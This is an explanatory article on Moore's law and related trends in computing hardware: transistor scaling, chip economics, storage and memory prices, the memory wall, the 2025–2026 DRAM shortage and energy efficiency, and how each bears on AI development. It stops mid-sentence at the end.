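# Moore's law, exponential growth in computing, and the pace of AI development

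## What does Moore's law say?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It describes a manufacturing trend, and nothing in physics requires it to hold. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and co-founded the chipmaker Intel in 1968, described the trend in 1965. He first put the doubling time at one year, then revised it to two years in 1975. Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, coined the name in the mid-1970s.

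Moore's law comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because AI systems run on chips, and building the largest systems takes an enormous amount of computation. Commentators often use the term for any rapid improvement in computing, such as denser chips, faster chips, lower prices or bigger data centres. Moore's own claim was narrower and began as an argument about cost.

### The cheapest size for a chip

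A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Combinations of transistors can do logic and arithmetic and store data. Until the early 1960s, engineers mostly wired transistors together by hand, along with other components such as resistors, capacitors and diodes. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds the components and their wiring on a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a wafer, a round slice of silicon, and then cut it up. Fairchild announced the first silicon integrated circuit in 1961. It had four transistors, according to Chris Mack, a specialist in chip manufacturing, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

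These early chips cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and the main customers were NASA and the US military. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), an article for the trade magazine *Electronics*, Moore argued that chips would become the cheaper option. He observed that a piece of silicon in its package costs about the same whether it holds ten components or twenty, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But silicon wafers have random defects, and a larger circuit is more likely to contain one, which reduces the yield, the share of finished chips that work. Past a certain size, the cost of the discarded chips outweighs the saving.

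A simple model, which is not Moore's own, reproduces the U-shaped curve. Let C be the cost of making one chip, working or not, let n be the number of components on it, and let m be the number of components over which one fatal defect occurs on average. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−n/m), and the cost per working component is

C × e^(n/m) / n.

This cost is lowest when n equals m. With C at $10 and m at 50, a component costs $1.22 on a 10-component chip, 54 cents on a 50-component chip and $1.34 on a 150-component chip. If engineers halve either the area of each component or the number of defects per unit of area, m doubles to 100. The cost per component is then lowest on a 100-component chip, at 27 cents. Better manufacturing thus lowers the minimum cost per component and moves it to chips with more components.

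Many of Moore's contemporaries thought low yields would rule this out. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled that only 10 to 20 per cent of individual transistors worked at the time. For an eight-transistor circuit, critics raised the upper figure to the eighth power, which gives about three working circuits in a million. Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that they wrongly treated each transistor's failure as independent. Defects take up space, so one defect can destroy two neighbouring transistors, and a side-by-side pair runs about the same risk as a single transistor.

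In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. His curve for 1962 had its lowest point at about 10, according to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history of the idea. For 1970, Moore expected the lowest cost per component at about 1,000 components, with each costing a tenth as much as in 1965. Because a 1970 chip would have twenty times as many components, it could cost twice as much to make as a 1965 chip.

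A second graph extended the forecast to 1975. Its five data points began with Fairchild's 1959 planar transistor, counted as a single component, and continued through the company's early integrated circuits. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short online history, dates the points from 1959 to 1964, the year of an internal Fairchild draft. But Moore remembered the last one as a 1965 device with about sixty components, still in the laboratory when he wrote. The points lay close to a line showing the number of components doubling every year. Moore extended the line ten years to predict 65,000 components on the cheapest chip of 1975.

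Five products from one company are thin evidence for a thousandfold extrapolation, and Moore did not claim much precision for it. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, he said that precision had not mattered to his argument that in ten years the cheapest way to buy a component would be as part of a very complex chip. Tuomi points out that Moore considered only manufacturing and treated the costs of designing chips and building factories as negligible. Moore also counted components of every kind. Transistors became the standard unit later, when a new type of circuit made most of the other parts unnecessary.

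### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles every T years grows over t years by a factor of 2^(t/T). Doubling every year for ten years therefore multiplies it by 2^10, or 1,024, which is how Moore got from roughly 64 components to 65,000. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so one that grows by 41 per cent a year doubles about every two years.

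Over decades, small differences in the doubling time lead to very large differences in the number of components. Tom Halfhill, writing in Microprocessor Report (2004), started from 50 components in 1965 and calculated the number in 2004 under three versions of Moore's law. The last column shows his results.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Components per chip in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
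| 12 months | 100% | 1,024 times | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100 times | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 41% | 32 times | 37 million |

The Intel processors that Halfhill listed for 2004 had between 125 million and 592 million transistors. Doubling every year would have given more than 40,000 times as many. Doubling every 24 months gives somewhat too few, partly because it applies the slower rate to the first decade, when the number per chip doubled about once a year.

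Graphs of such growth nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a change in the doubling time appears as a bend. The scale makes trends easy to compare but hides how large they are. On Moore's graph each unit of height was one doubling, and he later remarked that this made it hard to see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand.

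### From one year to two

Moore returned to his forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, a 1975 conference speech, and asked where the growth since 1959 had come from. Doubling every year for those sixteen years implied an increase of about 65,000 times. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these account for a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip on insulation and wiring.

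The factors of 20, 32 and 100 amount to 4.3, 5 and 6.6 doublings, so cleverness, with 6.6, had supplied over 40 per cent of the total. Moore believed it was nearly exhausted. Intel was developing a memory chip, the charge-coupled device, whose components were so close together that better layout could add at most another factor of four. Growth would then have to come only from larger chips and finer lines. Moore rounded the lost share to a half, which meant a doubling every two years instead of every year. He expected the rate to slow gradually, reaching this level by about 1980. But charge-coupled memories failed because stray radiation from the packaging wiped out stored bits, and the slower rate set in at once.

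Tuomi argues that the 1965 forecast had not come true by 1975. The chip at the end of Moore's 1975 graph stored 16,384 bits, and Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, but the forecast required about 64,000. Even on the lowest of these counts, the forecast was too high by a factor of four, or two doublings out of ten, which is a modest error for a line through five points. Tuomi's more serious objection is that Moore had forecast the size of the *cheapest* chip in 1965, but by 1975 was plotting the *most complex* chips that anyone could make. Mollick (2006), in a study of how the law's meaning changed, adds that Moore's graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because Moore left out chips that fell well short of what manufacturers could have built. From then on the line described the most advanced chips, and most products lay below it, some by a factor of a thousand.

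With that qualification, two years is a fair long-run average. According to figures Tuomi collected, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is one doubling every 24 or 25 months. But the pace varied widely within that period, with Tuomi's fitted doubling times ranging from 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors to 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

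The best-known version of the law has a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." He told Engineer Live that the figure probably came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, and that House's rule was about computing power. House reasoned that a chip's performance would double sooner than its transistor count, because transistor counts were doubling every two years and each new generation of transistors also switched faster (an effect of Dennard scaling, which ended around 2005). Writers then applied House's figure to transistor counts. The confusion is understandable, since Moore also said in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended* that transistor counts had themselves doubled every 18 months "for a while".

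### Transistors, speed, price and quantity

Chip performance can be measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's rating depends on how precisely it stores each number. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, and many newer chips run faster in shorter, less precise formats, so a fair comparison uses the same format for every chip.

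Price-performance is the computing performance that one dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it for GPUs in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. GPUs are processors that do many calculations at once, and they are the main hardware for AI. The series uses theoretical peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. It is measured in FLOP, whereas FLOP/s is a rate. A thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10^24 FLOP. Running them for 60 days doubles the training compute without any improvement in hardware.

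More transistors, faster chips, cheaper computing and more total computing are therefore four different trends. People confuse them because they have often risen together, but each can change without the others. Mollick notes that Intel's 486 processor went from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with the same number of transistors. In 1998, Intel raised the transistor count of its Celeron from 7.5 million to 19 million while the clock speed stayed at 300 MHz. According to Tuomi, the added transistors were all memory.

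Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips in a 16-bit format has grown by 36 per cent a year. That is close to the pace of Moore's law, but Rahman credits specialised design for AI work as well as rising transistor counts and other manufacturing improvements. When chip prices rise, speed alone overstates the fall in the cost of computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI and computing, compares two Nvidia products, the P100 of 2016 and the recent GB300. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance at about 5.5 times the price after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

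Prices also depend on the market. When Moore spoke to Scientific American in 1997, a glut had cut the price of memory chips by 80 per cent in a year, far more than any advance in manufacturing could explain. A shortage or a dominant seller raises prices. Epoch AI observes that Nvidia's high margins give its GPUs worse price-performance than some rival AI chips.

Total computing power depends on how dense, fast and cheap chips are, and on how much buyers spend. A company that buys ten times as many chips gets ten times the computing power, even in a year when chips do not improve or get cheaper.

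## Why did the doubling continue for decades?

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. A server processor that Intel launched in 2014 had more than 5 billion, according to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*. That is about 21 doublings in 43 years. The doubling continued partly because, for most of this period, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The rest of the explanation is economic, because chipmakers earned enough from each generation of chips to pay for the next and lost sales when they were late with it.

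### What happens when a transistor shrinks

Most chips since the 1980s have used transistors called MOSFETs, in which current flows through a short channel in the silicon. An electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulation, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on and off. If engineers shorten the channel without changing anything else, the electric field from its far end reaches into the region that the gate should control, and the transistor turns on at too low a voltage.

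Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM set out a way round this problem in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They divided the voltages and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of the insulation, by the same number. They
multiplied the concentration of impurities that give silicon its electrical properties by that number. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so its strength stays the same, and the smaller transistor behaves like a scale model of the larger one. Moore had remarked in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*. Dennard and colleagues turned the remark into design rules, now known as Dennard scaling.

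If engineers multiply every dimension and every voltage by 0.7, the current through each transistor also falls to 0.7 of its old value. The other quantities can be calculated from these changes.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | New value as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | length × width | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | area ÷ insulation thickness | 0.49 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7 |
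| Switching delay | voltage × capacitance ÷ current | 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Power per unit of chip area | power ÷ area | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 = 1 |

At each step, twice as many transistors fit on the same piece of silicon. Each one switches in 70 per cent of the time, so the chip can run 43 per cent faster. Each also uses half the power, so the whole chip produces no more heat than before. A chip with 1 million transistors that runs at 100 MHz on 10 watts would be replaced by one of the same size with 2 million transistors, running at 143 MHz, still on 10 watts. After five such steps, the chip would have about 35 million transistors and run at almost 600 MHz, and it could still use the same power supply and fan.

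To test the rules, Dennard and colleagues built transistors with insulation 100 and 20 nanometres thick. They measured the current at a range of voltages and found that the two sets of curves nearly coincided once they adjusted the scales by the same factor of five. They attributed the exact match in current to luck because they could not measure the channel lengths precisely. They also found two things that did not scale. Thinner wires have more resistance, so signals on long wires do not speed up along with the transistors. Transistors also leak a little current when switched off, and this leakage falls off no more sharply in a small transistor than in a large one, so lowering the voltages makes it worse. Leakage was a minor concern in 1974, but it eventually stopped engineers from lowering voltages, ending Dennard scaling around 2005.

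Chipmakers did not follow Dennard's scaling rules closely even while the rules worked. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts in the late 1980s and early 1990s, because the rest of the computer required it, while the smallest features on chips shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Power depends on the square of the voltage. By the Council's formula, if features shrink to a quarter of their size at constant voltage and the clock speeds up in proportion, power per square millimetre rises 16-fold. Manufacturers later resumed lowering the voltage, but designers still went beyond the large gains that Dennard scaling allowed, and power per unit area kept rising.

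The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calls the scaling rules necessary but not sufficient for Moore's law to last for decades. Without savings in power, it argues, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. "Necessary" is a little strong, since transistor counts kept rising after 2005, but without the rules chipmakers would have run into the heat problem decades earlier. The rules were clearly not sufficient, because they explain why a smaller transistor was worth having but not how to print one or how soon. In the 1970s, chipmakers usually took three years to move to a new generation of manufacturing, and afterwards the gap varied between one year and five. The pace depended on how much money and effort the industry put in.

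### Paying for the next generation

Chips get cheaper to make as a factory makes more of them. Engineers find and remove the causes of defects, so a larger share of the chips on each wafer works. Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the fall were 20 per cent, a firm that had made eight million chips would be three doublings ahead of a rival that had made one million, and its cost per chip would be 51 per cent of the rival's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

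Mollick accepts that costs fell steeply as output rose but thinks the cause was economies of scale, where each chip costs less to make when a factory makes many at once. The difference matters because a latecomer can build a big factory but can't buy experience. Either way, the first firm to sell a new chip in volume could cut its price while rivals still had high startup costs.

The doubling also needed customers. From the 1970s, the biggest market was for DRAM, the memory chips that hold working data in nearly every computer. Manufacturers brought out a new generation with four times the capacity every two or three years, and a large share of customers upgraded each time. Mollick describes demand for new memory chips as almost bottomless, so chipmakers had reason to expect that they could sell what a more advanced factory produced.

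They needed that confidence because factories were becoming more expensive. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. By 2015 a large new plant cost about $14 billion. Moore's law partly offset the increase, since the number of transistors on a chip quadruples in those four years. A new factory that makes as many chips as the old one therefore costs half as much per transistor but twice as much per chip, so its owner has to sell more chips or charge more for them. Rock's law is less regular than Moore's. Factory costs seem to have levelled off for a time in the late 1990s, and some analysts regard the falling factory cost per transistor as a better guide to whether the industry can afford to continue.

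Research became more expensive too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity used in theories of economic growth:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the number of transistors on a chip as growing at a constant rate, doubling every two years. It measures research effort, rather than headcount, by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers. By this measure, the industry came to need more than 18 times as many researchers to double chip density as it had in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate had not changed, each researcher's contribution to it must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it had been.

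The result depends on counting every doubling as an equal amount of progress. Going from 2.5 billion transistors to 5 billion adds about a million times as many transistors to a chip as going from 2,300 to 4,600, so someone who counted added transistors would conclude that researchers had become vastly more productive. But percentage growth is the right measure for explaining why the doubling continued, because chipmakers had to deliver another doubling each time. Bloom and colleagues show that keeping the pace steady took steeply rising research effort, which had been doubling about once a decade.

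### From forecast to schedule

No chipmaker can move to a new generation of chips alone. To print finer lines, it needs new lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, as well as more accurate masks that carry the pattern, purer chemicals, and instruments that can find smaller defects. Separate companies make these, and all of them have to be ready at about the same time. A supplier may lose its customers if it finishes two years late, and if it finishes two years early, nobody can use its machine yet. A date that everyone believes in solves much of this problem, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. It also helps computer makers, who must design products for chips that do not yet exist.

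Moore understood this, according to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel. Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law to push his engineers, sell chips and beat other firms. Because Intel relied on outside companies for its materials and equipment, Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and later set up national and international roadmaps. Moore was more modest when he spoke to Mollick, saying he doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast or even paid it much attention. Both accounts can be true if the law became a planning tool some years after the speech, but Moore had reason to play down his salesmanship, and he was recalling the events thirty years later.

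Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, put the schedule in writing in 1993 when they drew up the first roadmap. An international version followed. Each roadmap listed the dimensions that chips should reach in each future year and the problems that had to be solved first, so suppliers could see where their products were needed. In the same decade, chipmakers made a concerted effort to release a new generation every two years, after two decades of irregular gaps.

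Firms that fell behind lost sales to competitors well before the roadmaps existed. Mollick's main example is the 64K DRAM, a memory chip that stored about 64,000 bits and went on sale around 1980. American companies had led the previous generation, the 16K chip, which three of them introduced in 1976. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government organised the country's five large electronics companies into joint research on chip manufacturing and paid $250 million, 40 per cent of the cost. For the 64K chip, most American firms tried new designs and processes that would also prepare them for the next generation, and nearly all ran into unexpected delays. The Japanese firms instead improved their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three-quarters of world DRAM sales. Only two American companies, Motorola and Texas Instruments, kept pace,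 by hurriedly redesigning their chips at enormous cost.

In Mollick's view, the American firms lost because they tried to move faster than Moore's law. A company that took on too much new technology at once would be late, while one that took on too little would have an inferior product. Being late would have mattered less before Japanese firms entered the market. If the few American firms able to make a new chip were all late, customers had to wait, and the whole generation of chips was delayed. Once both countries had capable firms, using different methods, a delay in one country gave firms in the other an opportunity.

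This is the earliest clear case in which keeping to the pace of Moore's law decided who won a market. It is less clear that the law itself created the pressure to keep up. According to Mollick, people in the industry did not closely identify its pace with Moore's law until the mid-1980s, after the Japanese had won. Falling production costs and a standardised product were enough to put latecomers at a disadvantage. Later, every firm could use the law and the roadmaps to predict the pace its rivals were likely to keep, which made falling behind easier to foresee and harder to excuse. Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law describes how the law changed from an observation into a target for "Intel and its competitors".

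### Did the law make itself true?

Many writers call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mack, for example, argues in IEEE Spectrum that engineers and companies kept it going because they saw its benefits and feared falling behind. A prophecy is self-fulfilling only if people's belief in it causes the predicted events. If they would have done the same things anyway, the prophecy was not self-fulfilling, even if they believed it and it came true.

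Mollick questions the claim because the prophecy kept changing. Between 1965 and 1975, it moved from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones. By the early 1980s, people in the industry were treating the law as a rule about memory chips, partly because microprocessors packed their transistors less densely and fell below the trend line. Later graphs included microprocessors again, but often showed speed instead of transistor counts. A forecast will rarely be wrong if people can choose afterwards which chips to count and what to measure.

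The rate that counted as Moore's law was also flexible. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months, a trend that accounted for 76 per cent of the variation. Nobody had predicted 26 months, but writers accepted this pace as Moore's law because it was roughly what they expected. Popular accounts also made the record look longer than it was. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had co-founded Intel with Moore, reused Moore's 1975 graph in articles in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had labelled it as a graph of *complex* integrated circuits, but Noyce dropped the qualification, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth in chips generally.

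These changes undermine the claim that a single prophecy from 1965 guided the industry. If people keep adjusting a forecast to fit events, its accuracy is not evidence that it caused them. But Mollick does not entirely reject the idea that the law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. He finds that it changed little for about two decades from the late 1970s, and that firms came to build their production schedules around it. He thinks foreign competition was critical in keeping the industry at that pace, at least at first.

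Some evidence suggests that expectations mattered in this later period. The move to a two-year cycle in the 1990s followed a deliberate effort, and nothing in the physics had changed to favour two years over three. Bloom and colleagues also found that research effort rose eighteenfold while the growth rate stayed almost exactly the same. That would be unlikely if researchers had simply made whatever progress they could, but one would expect it if firms spent whatever it took to hit a target. This inference is not secure, because computer sales were also growing fast and could have paid for more research without any target. Tuomi's figures for Intel processors also show that the growth rate was not really so constant.

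Sceptics reply that expectations cannot sustain progress that physics and demand do not allow. The failure of charge-coupled memories, which upset Moore's 1975 timetable, is an early example. Processor speed is a better test, because the same companies pursued both speed and density under the same roadmaps. Density kept increasing, but clock speeds stalled around 2005 when the heat became too great, and in 2007 the industry had to lower the roadmap's speed targets. A shared plan was not enough to overcome a physical limit. The Economist credits the industry with making the law self-fulfilling, but adds that this was possible largely because transistors improve as they shrink.

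Expectations can therefore explain some of the timing, such as why a generation arrived after two years instead of three and why so many suppliers were ready together. They cannot explain why smaller transistors worked better or why people bought them. In 2016 MIT Technology Review reported that the industry's latest roadmap expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2021, because making them smaller would no longer be economical. It also reported that the industry was abandoning the roadmap, and that Intel had delayed its next generation from 2016 to late 2017 and would leave longer gaps between later ones. Even Intel, the company most attached to Moore's law, had fallen behind despite the shared schedule. The forecast of an end did not bring one about either, and Intel has since developed several denser generations.

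## Did storage, memory and energy efficiency improve as fast?

For decades, storage, memory and energy efficiency improved at least as fast as transistor counts. All three have since slowed, and memory became several times more expensive in 2025 and 2026. The table shows how long each measure took to double or, for prices, to halve. By comparison, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years.

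| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Disk storage density | 1.5 years (1990–2005) | 5 years (2009–2014) |
| Price of disk storage | 1.5 years (2000–2010) | over 4 years (2010–2020) |
| Price of main memory | under 2 years (2000–2010) | about 5 years (2010–2020), then a steep rise |
| Computations per joule | 1.57 years (1950s–2000) | 2.6 years (after 2000) |

### Disks and training data

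A hard disk stores bits as magnetised patches on spinning platters. The first drives, in 1956, held about 2,000 bits per square inch. Density reached roughly 100 million bits per square inch around 1990 and 110 billion in 2005, so it doubled about every 2.2 years until 1990 and every 18 months after that. Moore called the later pace "flabbergasting". In 2005 Scientific American named the trend Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate.

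The trend slowed soon afterwards. In 2009 Kryder and a co-author projected that, if density kept growing by 40 per cent a year, a small two-platter drive would hold 40 terabytes and cost $40 by 2020. Each platter in such a drive held about 0.3 terabytes in 2009 and only 0.6 in 2014, so capacity grew by 15 per cent a year. Reaching the projected 20 terabytes per platter by 2020 would then have required growth of about 80 per cent a year. In 2024 Seagate announced a drive with 3 terabytes per platter, but its platters were larger than Kryder had assumed.

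The main obstacle was that each magnetised patch consists of grains, and if these are too small, ordinary warmth can flip them and erase the bit. Engineers can choose a material that holds its magnetisation more firmly, but then the drive's write head is too weak to change it. Seagate solved this by heating each spot with a laser while writing, but the technique took far longer to develop than the industry had expected. Floods in Thailand in 2011 also shut several disk factories and pushed up prices. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the news site Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review's *How far can we push computing?* (October 2026) says Kryder's law has slowed to a crawl.

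Hard disk prices followed a similar path. A terabyte cost about $10,000 in 2000, $100 in 2010 and $20 in 2020. The price fell by a factor of 100 in the first decade and by a factor of five in the second.

For AI, the most important result was that developers could afford to keep copies of much of the public web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has collected billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. To train its 2020 language model GPT-3, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes. At the prices above, the disks for one copy of the unfiltered text would have cost $450,000 in 2000 and $900 in 2020. Common Crawl needed far more space because it stores whole pages from many crawls.

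Storage was less of an obstacle for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that researchers released in 2009. Its best-known part, about 1.3 million images used in an annual competition, takes up roughly 150 gigabytes. Storing that much would have cost $1,500 in 2000, which a university laboratory could have paid. Labelling the pictures was harder, and the researchers hired thousands of people online to do it. Cheap disks probably helped more by letting websites host the millions of photographs from which the researchers chose.

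The storage slowdown after 2010 did little harm to text-based AI. If Kryder's forecast of $1 per terabyte had come true, OpenAI could have stored its 45 terabytes for $45 instead of $900, a trivial saving for a company training a large model. Developers who train on video have more to gain from cheaper disks, because video takes up far more space than text.

### The memory wall

A processor must copy data from a disk into main memory before working on it. Main memory, which is made of DRAM chips, is much faster than a disk and much more expensive per byte. A gigabyte of DRAM cost roughly $1,000 in 2000, $15 in 2010 and between $3 and $4 in 2020, so its price, like that of disks, fell much more slowly in the second decade.

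Speed matters as well as price. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that memory can deliver to the processor each second, and it has grown more slowly than the speed of processors. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall. Suppose that processor speed doubles every 1.5 years and bandwidth every 3.3 years. After ten years, they have grown by these factors:

- processor speed: 2^(10/1.5) ≈ 102
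- memory bandwidth: 2^(10/3.3) ≈ 8.2

The processor has pulled ahead by a factor of about 12 (102 ÷ 8.2). These rates are realistic, since *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found similar ones for Nvidia's data-centre chips.

The effect depends on how much work a program does with each byte. If a processor can perform 100 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, and a program performs 200 operations on every byte, the arithmetic takes twice as long as the delivery and the processor is always busy. A processor made ten years later can perform about 1,240 operations per byte delivered, so it finishes the 200 operations early and is idle 84 per cent of the time. The program runs about 16 times as fast as before, although the processor is 102 times as fast.

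Chip designers have several ways to reduce the time a processor spends waiting for data. They put small, fast memories on the processor itself to hold data that it uses often. They also let the processor switch to another task while one is waiting. Hennessy's lecture slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), note that running many tasks at once hides the delay but does not raise the bandwidth. If the tasks together need more bytes per second than the memory can supply, the processor still has to wait. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) raises the bandwidth itself. Manufacturers stack DRAM chips and place the stack beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. Nvidia began using HBM in its data-centre GPUs in 2016.

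The memory wall often limits how fast language models generate text. They produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. A model with 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can read about 3 terabytes per second, so reading the whole model takes about 20 milliseconds. Each token needs about 60 billion arithmetic operations, which the chip could do in 0.06 milliseconds at its peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. If the chip served only one user, its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

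Companies avoid most of this waste by generating text for many users at once, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. But serving more users or longer conversations takes more memory, because the chip must also store intermediate results for each conversation, known as the key-value cache, which grows with the conversation's length. The memory wall limits training less because the chip processes many examples together and does more arithmetic with each parameter it reads.

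### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices have often risen and fallen with supply, as in the glut of 1997, but the recent rise is exceptionally large. The contract price of a common chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Fortune figures cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, or about $15 per gigabyte, which is roughly what shoppers paid in 2010. Its figure for the previous peak, in 2018, was about $1 per gigabit, though that covered only server memory.

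TechRadar reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped, measured in bits, rose by only about 4 per cent. The average price per bit must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Prices rose because data-centre owners were bidding for a supply that could not grow quickly, not because the technology had got worse.

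*AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that AI increased demand for ordinary memory because data centres needed more of it for larger models and longer conversations. AI also led manufacturers to give priority to HBM and other advanced products, which left less capacity for ordinary DRAM. The article adds that Nvidia was reportedly considering stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12 for a future GPU, the Rubin Ultra. Each GPU would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50 per cent more GPUs.

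New factories will take years to relieve the shortage. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest manufacturers, expect it to last for years despite rising investment, partly because production has become more complex (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). One new SK Hynix plant, budgeted at $13 billion, will not open until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030*). SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier.

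Consumers are paying too. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, citing the cost of memory, and that Microsoft's Xbox costs a third more than a year ago. AI companies can outbid most other buyers, but they also get less for their money. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash storage chips would take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, when their total spending would rise by half. On this forecast, for every $100 these companies spend in 2026, they would have $53 left for everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. In 2027 they would spend $150 but have only $48 left for those things.

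The forecast depends on how long prices keep rising, and experts disagree about that. SK Hynix's finance chief expects supply to stay tight through 2030, but the company benefits when customers fear a shortage, because manufacturers are now asking customers to sign contracts of up to five years and pay part of the cost in advance. Hindustan Times reports that SK Hynix has already sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, whereas Root.cz reports only that long-term agreements cover more than half of the company's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028.

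TrendForce expects an earlier end. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise another 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, much less than earlier in the year. 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守* reports a later TrendForce outlook. In its main scenario, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, as new factories open and companies build data centres more slowly. In its pessimistic scenario, prices start falling in late 2027.

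### Computations per joule

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, and his colleagues found that the number of computations computers could perform per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in one second) had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1950s. The press soon called this Koomey's law. In *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, Koomey quotes the magazine's rounded figure of 18 months.

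In 2016, Koomey and Sam Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, re-examined the data and found that after 2000 the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years. Over ten years, efficiency grows 83-fold with a doubling time of 1.57 years and 14-fold with one of 2.6 years. The end of Dennard scaling explains much of the change, because engineers could no longer save energy by lowering the voltage with every generation.

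Some products still improved much faster. AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, doubling every 1.2 years. But AMD's measure reflected typical laptop use, in which the processor is idle much of the time, and idle-time savings matter less in an AI data centre that runs its chips hard all day. For AI supercomputers, Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues that found efficiency growing by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate it doubles every 2.4 years, close to the slower version of Koomey's law.

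Efficiency determines how much computing a data centre can do with a given power supply:

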